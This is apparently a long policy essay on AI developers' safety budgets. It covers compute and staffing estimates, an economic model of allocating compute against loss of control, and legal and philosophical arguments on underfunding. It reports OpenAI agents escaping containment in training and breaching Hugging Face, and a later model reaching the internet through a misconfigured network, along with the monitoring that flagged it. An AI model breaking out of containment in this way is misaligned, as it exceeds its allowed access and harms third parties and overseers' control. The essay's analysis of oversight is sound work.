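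OpenAI had foreseen this kind of harm. Nobody could have been expected to predict the victim or the date, and hindsight makes one sentence in a long table look more prominent than it was. The break-in also fell far below OpenAI's bar for severe harm. Still, it can hardly be called an unknown risk that a limited search missed.

OpenAI seems to have ranked the risk of harm during development too low. For a model rated "High" in cybersecurity, its framework required security controls during development, but required safeguards against a misaligned model only for large-scale use inside the company. Only the higher "Critical" rating required the full safeguards during development. The agents broke out before release. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* reports that the incident made the company realise its safety assumptions had not been strong enough.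 The cybersecurity category worked better for Astra, which OpenAI rated Critical on 1 September, before its release, and placed under stronger safeguards.

OpenAI has faced the choice between investigating a system and holding it back within its own company. In August it announced that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, much of which dates from 2023, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. It paused some work in the meantime. Amelia Glaese, its vice president of research and safety, said people would be "unable to proceed with their workloads" until training runs met the new requirements.

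Under the main review changes described in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model needs one safety review before it moves from research to staff use and another before public release. OpenAI also prepares safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a given use. It trains its frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out of containment. It also monitors all internal use of models with tools, which adds about 20 percent in compute overhead, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026).

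OpenAI replayed the recorded activity from July through its new monitoring system. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. This is encouraging but weak evidence, since OpenAI built the system with this incident in mind. A separate escape in September is better evidence. Containment failed again when a model in training used a misconfigured part of the network to reach the internet, but this time the monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

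Outside researchers may provide a further check. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced in November that four organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, would evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. It is less clear who ranks the risks inside the company. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

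### Money for what is on no list

Better testing for a danger already on the list might have prevented the July break-in, which is an argument for spending the whole budget on known severe risks. Other dangers, such as the past-tense loophole, weren't on any list until someone found them by chance. A team has to decide whether to set aside a fixed share of its budget for finding more unlisted dangers.

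OpenAI's first framework planned a dedicated workstream for "unknown unknowns" beside its tracked categories. The 2025 version replaces it with a second list of risks and periodic reviews, but every risk on that list has already been named. The European code requires some open-ended testing, and Google DeepMind says it keeps looking for new areas of risk. Anthropic's policy requires a senior officer to ensure that the work has sufficient resources, but it doesn't reserve any of them for open-ended searching.

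The strongest reason for a fixed share is that calculations of expected benefit leave out unimagined harms, so a team that decides case by case will never search for them. Relying on leftover money doesn't solve this because there may be none left. In the example with 20 risks, the screen flags at least four of them 44 percent of the time, and the follow-up tests then use up the whole budget.

Reserving money to search for unknown risks leaves less for dangers that people have good reason to fear. Open-ended searching is also hard to supervise, since almost any project a researcher enjoys can pass as exploration.

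| Full tests the team can still afford | Money reserved for open-ended search | Real listed risks found on average |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | None | 1.50 |
| 3 | $2 million | 1.33 |
| 2 | $4 million | 1.00 |

If the team reserves $2 million, it can expect to find 0.17 fewer real risks. This is worthwhile if a $2 million search finds an equally serious unlisted danger more than about one time in six. Reserving a second $2 million lowers the expected number by another 0.33, so the extra search would have to succeed about one time in three. The team loses less with the first reserve because it gives up only the fourth test, and the screen often flags fewer than four risks. The expected loss is therefore fairly small only for a modest reserve. It matters even less if the team follows up the most severe flagged risks first, because the team then gives up a test of the least severe one.

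This supports reserving a small fixed share of the budget for searches if a developer can already follow up its worst flagged risks. A developer that has flagged a possible catastrophe and can't yet afford to test for it should pay for that test first. Nobody knows the right percentage, and the only way to improve on a guess is to record what the searches find. It will take a while for that record to be informative. Even if each $2 million search had a one-in-six chance of success, five in a row would find nothing 40 percent of the time, so a team shouldn't abolish the reserve after one year without findings.

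## What AI developers spend on safety research

In the example of the 20 risks, the safety team had an assumed budget of $10 million. Real budgets are harder to determine because AI developers publish little about what they spend on safety research, and outsiders have to estimate the rest. The most direct evidence covers one company during one week of July 2026.

### Promises and paper counts

In July 2023 OpenAI pledged compute to superintelligence alignment, meaning alignment research for AI systems far more capable than people. Gan (2026) explains in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* that the pledge covered 20 percent of the compute OpenAI had secured up to then, spread over four years. A Bloomberg Opinion column in Mint overstates it as 20 percent of OpenAI's computing power. If a company's compute doubles every year, a fifth of what it has today will be little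 more than 1 percent of what it has four years later.

According to the column, OpenAI dissolved the team within a year, and its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left. The pledge is evidence of what OpenAI was willing to announce in 2023 but poor evidence of what it spent, because the team that would have used the compute lasted less than a quarter of the four years.

In 2024 Yoshua Bengio and other researchers called in the journal *Science* for companies to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. Because this recommendation covers whole budgets and includes work on ethical use, a developer that uses 6 percent of its compute for safety is not necessarily 27 points short of it.

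Published research is easier to count than spending. In 2024 Semafor reported a study by Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory, which found that about 2 percent of AI research concerned safety. The researchers used a database of 260 million scholarly articles and counted those that experts would consider highly relevant to AI safety. American authors published 172,621 AI papers between 2017 and 2021, and 5 percent were about safety, compared with 1 percent of Chinese papers. Worldwide, the number of safety papers more than quadrupled between 2017 and 2022.

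Semafor notes that the observatory's parent centre received over $100 million from Open Philanthropy, whose main backer is a prominent advocate of AI safety. A low figure suits such a funder, but the researchers used a definition of safety that goes beyond existential risks, which raises the figure.

A bigger weakness is the data's age, since most of it predates ChatGPT. Semafor adds that large technology companies have since published fewer papers, and OpenAI did not appear among the major contributors even in the earlier data. If a company stopped publishing its safety research, the 2 percent figure would fall even if its safety budget stayed the same.

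A newer analysis, *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, used a language model to estimate from their titles which of the developers' publications were about safety. The sample, described in *safety blogs*, consists of 59 OpenAI posts from 2016 to 2025, 86 Anthropic posts from 2021 to 2025, and 233 Google DeepMind papers from 2023 onwards. OpenAI averaged about six posts a year, so classifying one title differently would change its safety share for a typical year by 17 percentage points. The analysis also warns against comparing DeepMind with the other two, because its sample is a list of papers and theirs come from the front pages of company websites. Counts like these mostly measure what a company wants to publicise.

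### Counting people

A Bloomberg columnist asked the leading developers how many people they employ on safety. They declined to answer, so the columnist asked Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, to estimate the number. Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other online sources. It found 373 people working full time on making AI safe and trustworthy at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. That is less than 3.4 percent of the four companies' more than 11,000 employees.

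Glass.ai included people with vague titles such as "member of technical staff", participants in bug bounties (schemes that pay outsiders to report flaws) and safety fellows on temporary contracts, which could inflate the count. It would also have missed anyone whose online profile does not describe their work.

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all said the estimate was too low but again declined to give figures of their own. Anthropic said that safety was part of every key team's work and that Glass.ai's figure of 119 "materially understates" how many Anthropic staff work on reducing AI risks. xAI did not reply.

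Anthropic's objection is plausible, but even if Glass.ai had missed two out of every three safety workers, their share would be about 10 percent. People who work mainly on safety are therefore very probably a small minority at these companies, although the 3.4 percent estimate is unreliable.

Headcount is also a limited measure of effort. According to the column, a core team of roughly a dozen people, in a workforce of about 4,000, did most of the protein-folding research at DeepMind that won a Nobel Prize. Headcount captures less of the work each year as AI agents do more of it. Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next* that about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August 2026. A small safety team with many agents might do more than a large team without them.

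### Counting compute

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, sets out three kinds of measurement that Anthropic thinks the public should have about AI companies, including how they divide their compute. It also includes a snapshot of Anthropic's own figures. Soni reports that safety work took about 6 percent of the compute Anthropic used for AI research in a sample week, and 12 percent of the compute for research that AI carried out itself. The week was 13 to 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026).

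Anthropic called these figures conservative because it classified compute as capability work when it served safety and capability equally, so 6 percent is roughly a minimum. The company also had little reason to make its safety work look small, so it probably did not deliberately exaggerate the gap. But the figures cover only one week, which may not be typical, and Gan points out that the estimate depends on best-effort labels of each job's purpose.

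OpenAI's safety monitoring system adds 20 percent to the compute used by the work it covers, not to the company's total compute, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. If the system covered a quarter of OpenAI's compute, the overhead would be 5 percent of the total. OpenAI says it will not bill customers for the overhead.

Monitoring is also mostly a safeguard. It becomes risk inquiry when someone studies the alerts to learn how models misbehave, and the 20 percent figure does not separate the two uses.

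In August, OpenAI paused some of its work, including two weeks of reinforcement learning, a stage of training by trial and error, on its newest models. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) describes the company as shifting resources towards safety. During the pause, OpenAI ran smaller training jobs and evaluations to test its safeguards. But a company can also use idle chips to serve customers, so the length of a pause does not measure safety spending.

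### From shares to dollars

The prospectus Anthropic filed in October 2026, before selling shares to the public, allows a rough conversion into money. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. Serving paying customers cost $2.38 billion and serving free users at most $640 million, by Tom's Hardware's estimate. That leaves at least $5.93 billion for training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude.

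If all of the $5.93 billion went to research and the July week was typical, safety work used about $360 million of compute in six months, or 4 percent of total compute spending. Both assumptions are doubtful, and the estimate excludes salaries. Still, the true figure is more likely in the hundreds of millions of dollars than in the tens of millions or the billions.

The same accounts show how a share can mislead. Anthropic spent at least $1.2 billion on training, research and internal use in the first half of 2025, and 6 percent of that would have been $72 million. It could have halved its safety share to 3 percent over the following year and still more than doubled its safety spending, to about $178 million. The share is useful for judging whether safety research keeps up with capability, but whether the company can pay for a particular test depends on the dollar amount.

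Anthropic also told investors that demand for its compute has historically exceeded supply. In a passage Gan quotes, it described its compute as a single pool that it plans "on a total basis rather than by individual workload". A company that plans this way may not know exactly what it spends on safety until someone labels its computing jobs by purpose.

Anthropic has $131 billion on hand of the $141 billion it has raised, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) cites a tally of compute, chip and data-centre agreements worth up to $807 billion over the coming decade, though some are conditional. Anthropic's operating loss was $693 million in the first half of 2026, on revenue of $16.3 billion.

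Anthropic disclosed in the prospectus that it had delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns. Mowshowitz thinks the company nevertheless understated its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, and reads the filing as a refusal to slow down unless other developers do too. Five weeks later, Anthropic slowed down slightly on its own.

### Anthropic's November measures

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining for its next frontier model from November to January. According to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, he said that no incident had prompted the delay of at least six weeks and that the company wanted to meet a higher standard of safety first. He considered six weeks substantial because the leading American AI companies are often only a few months apart.

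Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees, mostly from teams that train and run its models, to work on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. It was now moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders. This second transfer nearly doubled Anthropic's safety staff if Glass.ai's estimate of 119 was right, but the increase was proportionally smaller if, as Anthropic said, that estimate was much too low.

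Some of the transferred staff will work on protecting model weights from theft, which is important but reveals little about how a model might cause harm. People from the pretraining team also have less to do while pretraining is on hold. The number of transferred staff still working on safety after January will be better evidence than the number who moved in November.

Scripps News quotes Amodei as saying that setbacks in launching models had led to "costly delays". Such a cost is mostly delayed revenue, and a company can lose revenue without spending more on research. But the delay gives the transferred staff time to work, so its value depends on what they find.

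Anthropic will also try a 14-day waiting period after training each model that advances the frontier. During that period, staff may not use the model for capability research, but they may use it for security, alignment and safety work once the company has cleared it for internal use. Safety researchers will therefore get the company's best model before capability researchers do, a transfer of resources that headcounts and compute shares would not measure.

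### Why nobody can add the figures up

| Figure | What it is a share of | Who produced it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (2024) | Published AI research | University researchers | Old data, and unpublished work is missing |
| Under 3.4% (2026) | Staff at four developers | A business intelligence firm | Depends on what people put online |
| 6% (July 2026) | Anthropic's compute for AI research | Anthropic | One week, with best-effort labels |
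| 20% (August 2026) | Compute cost of the work OpenAI monitors | OpenAI | Size of the monitored work unknown |

Each percentage in the table is a share of something different, so adding or averaging them would be meaningless. Converting them to a common unit would not help much, because they use different definitions of safety research. Glass.ai counted staff who keep AI systems secure or prevent them from causing psychosis in users. OpenAI's pledge covered only the alignment of systems that did not yet exist.

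EconoTimes reported Anthropic's 12 percent figure as the share of research compute used by AI-led work of any kind. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* gave 6 to 12 percent as the share for "safety monitoring", which is only one kind of safety work. Ghaffary and Soni both describe 6 and 12 percent as safety shares, so EconoTimes probably misread the 12 percent.

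Much research serves both safety and capability. A method for making a model follow instructions reduces the chance that it does something nobody wanted, and also makes it a better product. Suppose a company spends 6 percent of its research compute purely on safety, 74 percent purely on capability and 20 percent on work that serves both. It could truthfully report a safety share of 6, 16 or 26 percent, depending on whether it counted none, half or all of the mixed work. Two companies with identical research could therefore report safety shares that differ by a factor of more than four.

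Outsiders cannot easily check these figures. Gan cites research suggesting that a cloud provider can tell whether a customer is training a model or running one, but telling safety research from capability research is harder. In September 2026 six AI and chip companies signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls and outside audits, but Gan notes that it sets no amount of compute for safety research. Anthropic plans to let evaluators from several outside organisations monitor its measurements. If other developers used the same definitions, outsiders could at least compare the numbers over time and between companies.

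### A model of dividing the compute

Even perfect figures would not show how much a larger safety share would achieve. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, tries to work this out with a mathematical model of one developer. The developer starts by giving 50 percent of its compute to capability research, 5 percent to safety research and 45 percent to customers. Gan assumed this split, although the 5 percent is close to the 4 percent that Anthropic's figures suggest.

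The model covers the 18 months from when AI can automate coding to when it surpasses the best human experts. The developer's compute doubles every six months, so even a constant share of it grows. The speed of capability research rises only with the square root of its compute, so halving that compute cuts the speed to about 71 percent of what it would have been and delays the end of the period by 4.1 months.

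In the model, catastrophe means a permanent loss of human control over AI. Part of the risk builds up every month, because an AI system in use has repeated chances to act against its developer's intentions. The rest comes with each gain in capability, however quickly it arrives. Knowledge from safety research reduces all later risk in the same proportion. If *H* is the total risk accumulated over the 18 months, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*). Gan sets *H* at about 1.39, which makes the probability 75 percent.

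Safety research has diminishing returns. When safety gets 5 percent of compute, half of the learning happens without dedicated compute, for example when staff study models already in use. The other half grows with the square root of safety compute, so doubling the share to 10 percent speeds up learning by only about a fifth.

A regulator then tries to make the catastrophe as unlikely as possible, within two limits. Customers may lose no more than 11.5 percent of the services they would have received during the 18 months, and no advance in capability may be delayed by more than 12 months. If customers give up compute at a constant rate, the safety share can rise to 14.8 percent while the customers' share falls to 35.2 percent, and the probability of catastrophe drops from 75 to 58 percent.

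Spending the safety compute early works better. In the best such plan Gan found, safety research starts with more than a third of all compute and returns to 5 percent by the halfway point in capability. Capability research keeps its 50 percent throughout, and the probability falls to 51 percent. Safety knowledge gained early protects against nearly all of the risk still to come. Customers also lose less when their share of compute is cut early, because there is less compute then and the models are not as good.

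The fall from 75 to 51 percent is easier to interpret as a cut of almost half in *H*, from 1.39 to 0.71. When Gan starts from a probability of 25 percent, the same approach lowers it to 14 percent, which also cuts *H* by almost half. The model's result is this proportional cut, and the probabilities depend on the starting point Gan chooses.

### Who should give up the compute

A developer can take extra safety compute from customers or from capability research. Taking it from customers reduces their service but keeps capability progress on schedule. Taking it from capability research slows that progress, so customers wait longer for better models. Slower progress gives safety knowledge more time to accumulate, but the developer also spends longer at each level of danger. On balance, in Gan's main case, a unit of compute taken from capability research removes 25 percent more risk than one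 taken from customers.

Whether that is worth the delay depends on how much compute customers can use after the 18 months, when capability research no longer needs its share. If they can use all the freed compute immediately, their share rises to 95 percent and each month of delay harms them a lot, so customers should give up the compute. If the freed chips are unsuitable for serving customers, their share stays at 45 percent and delay harms them little, so capability research should give up compute too. The break-even point is a customer share of 63.5 percent after the 18 months.

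That point depends on the assumptions. The more compute customers give up, the stronger the case for taking it from research instead, because each further cut hurts customers more. A larger starting share for capability research also strengthens that case, because taking one percentage point from it then causes less delay. If that share is above 64 percent, the compute should come from research no matter how much customers can use later.

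Gan applies this to Anthropic's accounts, in which at least 73 percent of compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers. On that basis capability research should pay. But the 73 percent includes free users, Anthropic's own use of Claude and some safety research. Removing Tom's Hardware's estimate for free users leaves 66 percent, and removing 6 percent of the remainder for safety leaves 62 percent, just under the threshold. Gan accepts that the true share may be below the threshold. For OpenAI, the estimated share was above it in 2024, at about three quarters of compute spending, and below it in 2025, at about half.

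The answer is even more sensitive to how quickly extra services lose their value to customers. Gan assumes that four times as much service is worth twice as much. If it were worth only about 1.4 times as much, the cut should come from research even when customers can use all the freed compute. If it were worth about 2.8 times as much, the cut should come from services to customers even when they can use none of the freed compute. Nobody has measured this value well enough to choose between these cases, though short-run estimates of demand for AI services point towards the lower figure.

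### Why the results are not forecasts

The 75 percent is an input that Gan took from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, along with the 18 months and the 12-month limit on delay. Gan also used the example to set the productivity of safety research, by assuming that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the probability from 75 to 40 percent and calculating how productive the research must be for that to happen. Since the model is built on the assumption that a year of safety work helps this much, its result that more safety work helps is unsurprising.

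The model also assumes that the danger ends after 18 months, and its results depend heavily on this assumption. In a version where the danger at the end of the period persists and fades only as knowledge grows, the probability of catastrophe starts at 99.98 percent, and a constant safety share of 14.5 percent lowers it to 99.25 percent. In another version, safety research is less productive, becomes less useful as models improve and also speeds up capability progress. The same share then lowers the probability only from 98.6 to 98.1 percent.

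Gan's model has a single developer and represents its rivals as a fixed deadline. It therefore cannot include the possibility that customers who lost service would move to a less careful competitor, which might raise the risk from that competitor. It also measures services by an index instead of revenue, so it does not determine who would bear the financial cost.

The advice on timing is more robust than the probabilities. Safety's share should fall relative to the customers' share over the 18 months unless safety research becomes more productive very quickly, and even a threefold improvement would not reverse this. This assumes that the danger is concentrated in that period and that regulators give a unit of service the same weight no matter when customers lose it.

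## When underfunding is a choice

A developer's small safety budget may be a constraint, meaning a limit it could not have removed at reasonable cost, or a choice, meaning a limit it set itself or kept by deciding to spend elsewhere. Spending figures seldom show which, because a company that devotes 6 percent of its research compute to safety may be unable to spare more or may prefer to train its next model. Political philosophers and human rights lawyers have studied the same ambiguity in governments that say they can't afford reforms, and legal scholars have studied it in companies that sold untested chemicals.

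### Whether the developer would succeed if it tried

Estlund (2011), in *Human Nature and the Limits (If Any) of Political Philosophy*, proposes that a person can do something if and only if she would tend to succeed if she tried and didn't give up. Someone might draw the jack of hearts from a shuffled pack, but she isn't able to do it, because trying harder wouldn't help. Joe cares so little about his neighbour that he will certainly never help her, but he is able to, because he would tend to succeed if he tried. His indifference therefore doesn't excuse him.

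On this definition, a developer is able to run an evaluation if its staff would produce a usable result if management ordered the work and kept backing it. A developer that has never paid for the evaluation may still be able to run it.

Companies often give reasons that seem to lie between unwillingness and inability, such as that the board would never approve the money. Estlund separates what people can't do from what they can't bring themselves to do. In a later paper, Estlund describes Bill, who is able to take out his garbage but is too selfish to bring himself to do it. His selfishness doesn't exempt him, and it wouldn't exempt him if everybody shared it. The same applies to an industry in which no board will pay for a test, unless a company can show that it would lose too much to less careful rivals.

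Estlund does allow such facts a role in planning. Some men can't stand to be at a business meeting with a woman, and the organiser may have to plan around them, but they are still required not to discriminate. A safety team drawing up next year's plan may likewise have to treat the board's refusal as fixed, but the board can't cite its own refusal as proof that the company was unable to test. According to Mint, Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research team until he quit in February, wrote in his farewell note that he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". That is a difficulty of will, which on Estlund's view doesn't remove the duty.

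Predictable unwillingness can still affect what a developer ought to do. Estlund discusses Professor Procrastinate, a character invented by the philosophers Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter. The professor ought to agree to review a book and then write the review, but if he agrees, he will never write it. Jackson and Pargetter conclude that he ought not to agree. A developer is in a similar position if it knows its management will never pay for the necessary tests. Management's unwillingness doesn't excuse skipping the tests, but it is a strong reason not to release the model.

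Estlund's definition is least convincing when something in a person's mind stops him from trying. Suppose the Olympic swimmer Michael Phelps had a phobia of jellyfish so strong that he could not make himself enter the water to save a drowning person. He would easily succeed if he tried, so under the definition he is able to save them. Southwood notes in *The feasibility issue* that many people find this mistaken. The example matters less for a company, which can overrule or replace managers who refuse to approve the money.

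It is harder to judge whether a whole industry is choosing to underfund safety research. Lawford-Smith (2012), in *Understanding Political Feasibility*, counts a group as an agent only if its members have a procedure for deciding together and coordinating what they do. A fruit-pickers' union can bring in a harvest, while the same number of strangers, most of them unwilling, can't. An AI company is like the union, and the AI industry is closer to the strangers. So the industry may be unable to fund enough safety research even though every company in it could fund more.

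The main limitation of asking what would happen if the developer tried is that almost every plea of a small budget fails this test. Lawford-Smith points out that flying in pickers is feasible even if the nearest ones live several countries away, but it may not be worth the cost. Some philosophers therefore define the feasible as whatever one can achieve without undue cost. Southwood objects that whether something is feasible and whether it is very costly seem to be different questions. Keeping them apart helps when judging budgets, because the claims "we couldn't" and "it wasn't worth it" need different evidence.

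Feasibility also depends on time. In *Political Feasibility*, Gilabert and Lawford-Smith call a state of affairs feasible, roughly, if we could bring it about. They distinguish hard constraints, which rule an outcome out, from soft ones, which only make it less likely. Southwood gives the example that it is more feasible for Australia to close its offshore centres for asylum seekers within a year than within a week. A developer may be unable to assemble a team of biosecurity specialists by Friday but able to do so by next autumn, so anyone who says they can't do something should give the time frame they mean.

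### Who has to prove the shortage

Outsiders can rarely see what a company could have done, so it matters who has to prove whether it could have done more. Governments face a similar question under the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, which requires states to work towards rights such as health and housing to the maximum of their available resources. Any government can respond that it lacked the resources. According to *Maximum Available Resources*, a guide from the human rights network ESCR-Net, the United Nations committee that oversees the treaty put the burden of proof on the state in its General Comment 3 of December 1990. A state that blames a lack of resources for missing even its minimum obligations must show that it made every effort to use everything at its disposal, and that it gave those obligations priority.

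The committee counts help a state could get from abroad among its available resources, so a government that never asked for help has not shown that it lacked resources. The committee also says that a shortage never cancels the duty to monitor how far people are going without their rights. By analogy, a developer that says it lacks the money for risk research would have to show that it had sought shared tests or donated compute. Even if it proved the shortage, it would still have to give the public a list of the risks it had not examined.

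South African courts have had to apply similar language, because the country's constitution promises access to health care and housing within the state's "available resources". A state hospital in Durban refused dialysis to Thiagraj Soobramoney, an unemployed man of 41 whose kidneys had failed. *Thiagraj Soobramoney versus Minister of Health (KwaZulu-Natal)* (Chaskalson, 1997) sets out the Constitutional Court's reasons for rejecting his claim. The hospital had 20 dialysis machines, some in poor condition, and was treating 85 patients with equipment meant for about 60. It gave automatic access only to patients whose kidneys could recover. Others had to be eligible for a transplant, which Soobramoney's heart disease ruled out.

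The hospital had a good case. Nobody claimed that its written guidelines were unreasonable or unfairly applied. It wanted a bigger budget, but the province had told it there was no money. The province's health department had overspent by 152 million rand the year before and expected to overspend by 700 million. Soobramoney suggested keeping the unit open longer, but that would have required overtime or extra shifts and put more strain on worn machines. Treating one chronic patient twice a week cost about 60,000 rand a year, and the state would have had to offer the same to everyone in his condition.

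Soobramoney didn't dispute that the hospital had no money to treat him, but he argued that the state could find more. Chaskalson replied that a court will be slow to interfere with rational decisions that political bodies and medical authorities take in good faith, including decisions about the size of the health budget. The hospital therefore had to explain how it rationed dialysis, but the province faced much less scrutiny over why dialysis was so scarce. Scott and Alston, in *Adjudicating Constitutional Priorities in a Transnational Context*, argue that the judgment would be problematic if later courts repeated its approach. An obvious danger is that whoever sets a budget could excuse any failure by setting the budget low.

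In 2000 the same court decided the Grootboom case, brought by some 900 people who had lost their homes in an informal settlement and put up plastic shelters at a sports ground. The state must have a reasonable housing programme, according to the Constitutional Court of South Africa's synopsis of the ruling, *Government of the Republic of South Africa and Others v Grootboom*. The existing programme did not address the needs of people in desperate situations, according to ESCR-Net's *Government of the Republic of South Africa & Ors v Grootboom*. By that standard, a developer's testing programme would be unreasonable if it left out the gravest dangers.

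No treaty puts this burden on AI developers, although regulators could. A strict version would ask too much, because a company required to make "every effort" on every risk would have to spend all it had before it could claim a lack of funds. The committee avoids this by requiring "every effort" only for minimum obligations. Someone would have to define the equivalent minimum for AI, and the four risks named in the European code would be a natural place to start.

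Another weakness is that the party with the burden of proof also keeps the records. A company can show convincingly how carefully its safety team divided $10 million without explaining why the team got $10 million, so the proof has to come from whoever set that budget.

### Where the shortage came from

When an agent causes its own inability, an accuser has to look for the earlier decision that was at fault. An accuser can do this for budgets by using an idea from Lawford-Smith. She can't speak Portuguese, but she can enrol in a class, so in one sense she is able to speak it later. In the same way, what an agent can do next year depends partly on which of its present abilities it uses now.

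In 2011 South Africa's Constitutional Court applied much the same reasoning to a city. A property company wanted to evict 86 very poor people from a building in Johannesburg. Politicsweb's *Constitutional Court declares City of Johannesburg's Housing Policy Unconstitutional* reports that the court ordered the City to house them temporarily. The City had argued that it lacked the resources, but the court held that a city can't rely on having no budget for something it should have planned and budgeted for. Under that standard, the province in Soobramoney's case would have had to explain how it set its health budget.

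Every shortage traces back to some earlier decision. A start-up is short of testers because its founders chose to start it with little money, and a charity is short of money because its founders chose to set up a charity. The earlier decision therefore matters only if the agent could have foreseen the need in time to provide for it.

For most resources, it is possible to estimate how long they take to acquire. Suppose it takes 18 months to recruit and train people who can test a model for help with biological weapons. A developer that learned of the danger six months ago has a constraint. A developer that listed the danger three years ago and still has hired nobody has had time to build the team twice, so its shortage is now a choice, even if it began as a constraint. Outsiders can apply this rule from public documents without judging anyone's motives, because developers publish which dangers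 they track and when they added each one.

### Whether the money moved after an incident

An emergency can show what an organisation could have done all along. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI soon found the compute for its new monitoring system. Anthropic found more than 100 technical employees for safety work in November, though it said no incident had prompted the move. Earlier, either company might have said it could not spare the chips or the people.

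A company's fast spending after an incident is good evidence that it could have spent more earlier, but weaker evidence that it was at fault. If the incident showed that a danger was far more likely than anyone had reason to believe, the earlier, smaller budget may have been sensible. That defence fails if the company had already written the danger down and the main change was press coverage. OpenAI's case is mixed, because it had listed the danger but underrated it.

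Emergency spending may also be impossible to keep up. A family that misses the rent to pay for an urgent operation may not be able to pay for one every month. The comparison hardly fits a company with more than $100 billion on hand, but it may fit a small developer that stops all its other work for three weeks to repair a dangerous fault.

If an organisation moves no money after an incident, it may have had none to move, or it may still have been unwilling to spend what it had. Only its accounts could show which is true.

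### Chemicals that nobody tested

The chemical industry is the best-documented case of an industry that could have paid for tests and mostly didn't. Wagner (1997), in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products*, separates two kinds of uncertainty. Some questions are "trans-scientific", the physicist Alvin Weinberg's term for questions that can be put to science but that it can't answer. For example, to show with 95 percent confidence that a chemical causes cancer in fewer than one animal in a million, researchers would have to feed it to three million animals and compare them with three million others. Other uncertainty is preventable because ordinary tests would resolve it, but nobody has paid for them.

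Much of the uncertainty about chemicals was preventable. In 1984 the US National Research Council found no toxicity information for about 80 percent of an estimated 48,523 chemicals in commerce that needed no approval before sale. A full set of tests could be expensive, and cancer studies alone later cost $2 million to $4 million per chemical. But one or two laboratory tests were enough for a first screening.

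A lack of money doesn't explain the missing tests, because the best-selling chemicals could most easily bear the cost, yet makers tested them no more than the others. The council found no toxicity information for 78 percent of chemicals with annual production of at least a million pounds, and for 76 percent of those with less. The law did make a difference, since companies generally had to test drugs and pesticides before selling them, and the share with no information was only 25 percent for drugs and their ingredients and 38 percent for pesticides. The comparison is imperfect because drugs, unlike solvents, are meant to be swallowed. Still, it suggests that most makers of ordinary chemicals could have found the money for a basic test if a rule had required one.

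Thirteen years after the council's study, the Environmental Defense Fund's *Toxic Ignorance* (1997) found that the most basic safety facts were still missing for most of the important chemicals in American commerce, even though companies had had plenty of time to arrange screening tests.

Wagner explains why this was rational. Customers assumed that products were safe, so testing didn't increase sales, while a bad result could reduce sales and help people sue. A maker that did no research could usually avoid liability, because an injured person had to prove scientifically that the product had caused the illness. Wagner (2004) adds that when the stakes are high, companies resist producing incriminating research and also pay to discredit public research that suggests they cause harm. A company that can pay for that can hardly claim it lacks money for studies.

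Some of the neglect may have involved no decision. Wagner cites a study of nine companies by George Eads and Peter Reuter, who found that design work was split among so many departments that officials could wrongly assume somebody else had tested for safety. Such a gap is closer to a deliberate choice than to a constraint, though it fits neither very well, because the company could have closed it at little cost by making one person responsible.

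Her proposed remedy would shift the burden of proof to makers that had not done minimal testing before selling a product. Courts would presume that the product caused the plaintiff's illness, and the maker would have to prove otherwise. A maker that had done comprehensive, up-to-date testing and found little risk would be immune from lawsuits, even if the product later turned out to be harmful. Companies would get five to ten years' notice. Wagner (2022), in *When a Corporation’s Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm*, goes further and argues that the law must make companies rigorously investigate what they have deliberately avoided learning about widespread harms, as well as disclose what they already know.

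Her distinction also applies to AI, though the line falls in a different place. By the same statistics, showing that a model fails on fewer than one in a million requests of a given kind takes about three million answers without a failure. That is a large but ordinary computing job, far easier than feeding six million mice. It is much harder to establish whether those requests resemble what real people will ask. The clearest case of preventable uncertainty is whether published methods of bypassing safeguards work on a new model, because developers can retest them. The comparison is weaker in that toxicologists had an agreed list of basic tests. AI developers don't yet have one they all accept, so they can argue about whether a missing test belonged to the minimum.

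### Four organisations

The same plea of a small budget deserves a different answer depending on who makes it.

| | Would it succeed if it tried? | Can it prove a shortage? | Did its own decisions cause the shortage? | Do resources move when needed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large developer | Yes, for most tests | It hasn't | Mostly | Yes |
| DeepSeek (V3.2) | Yes, for cheap tests | It hasn't tried | Partly | No clear case yet |
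| University group | Not for the largest experiments | Usually | Rarely | Only if funders act |
| Public testing institute | Within its budget | Usually | No, the government's did | Only if the government acts |

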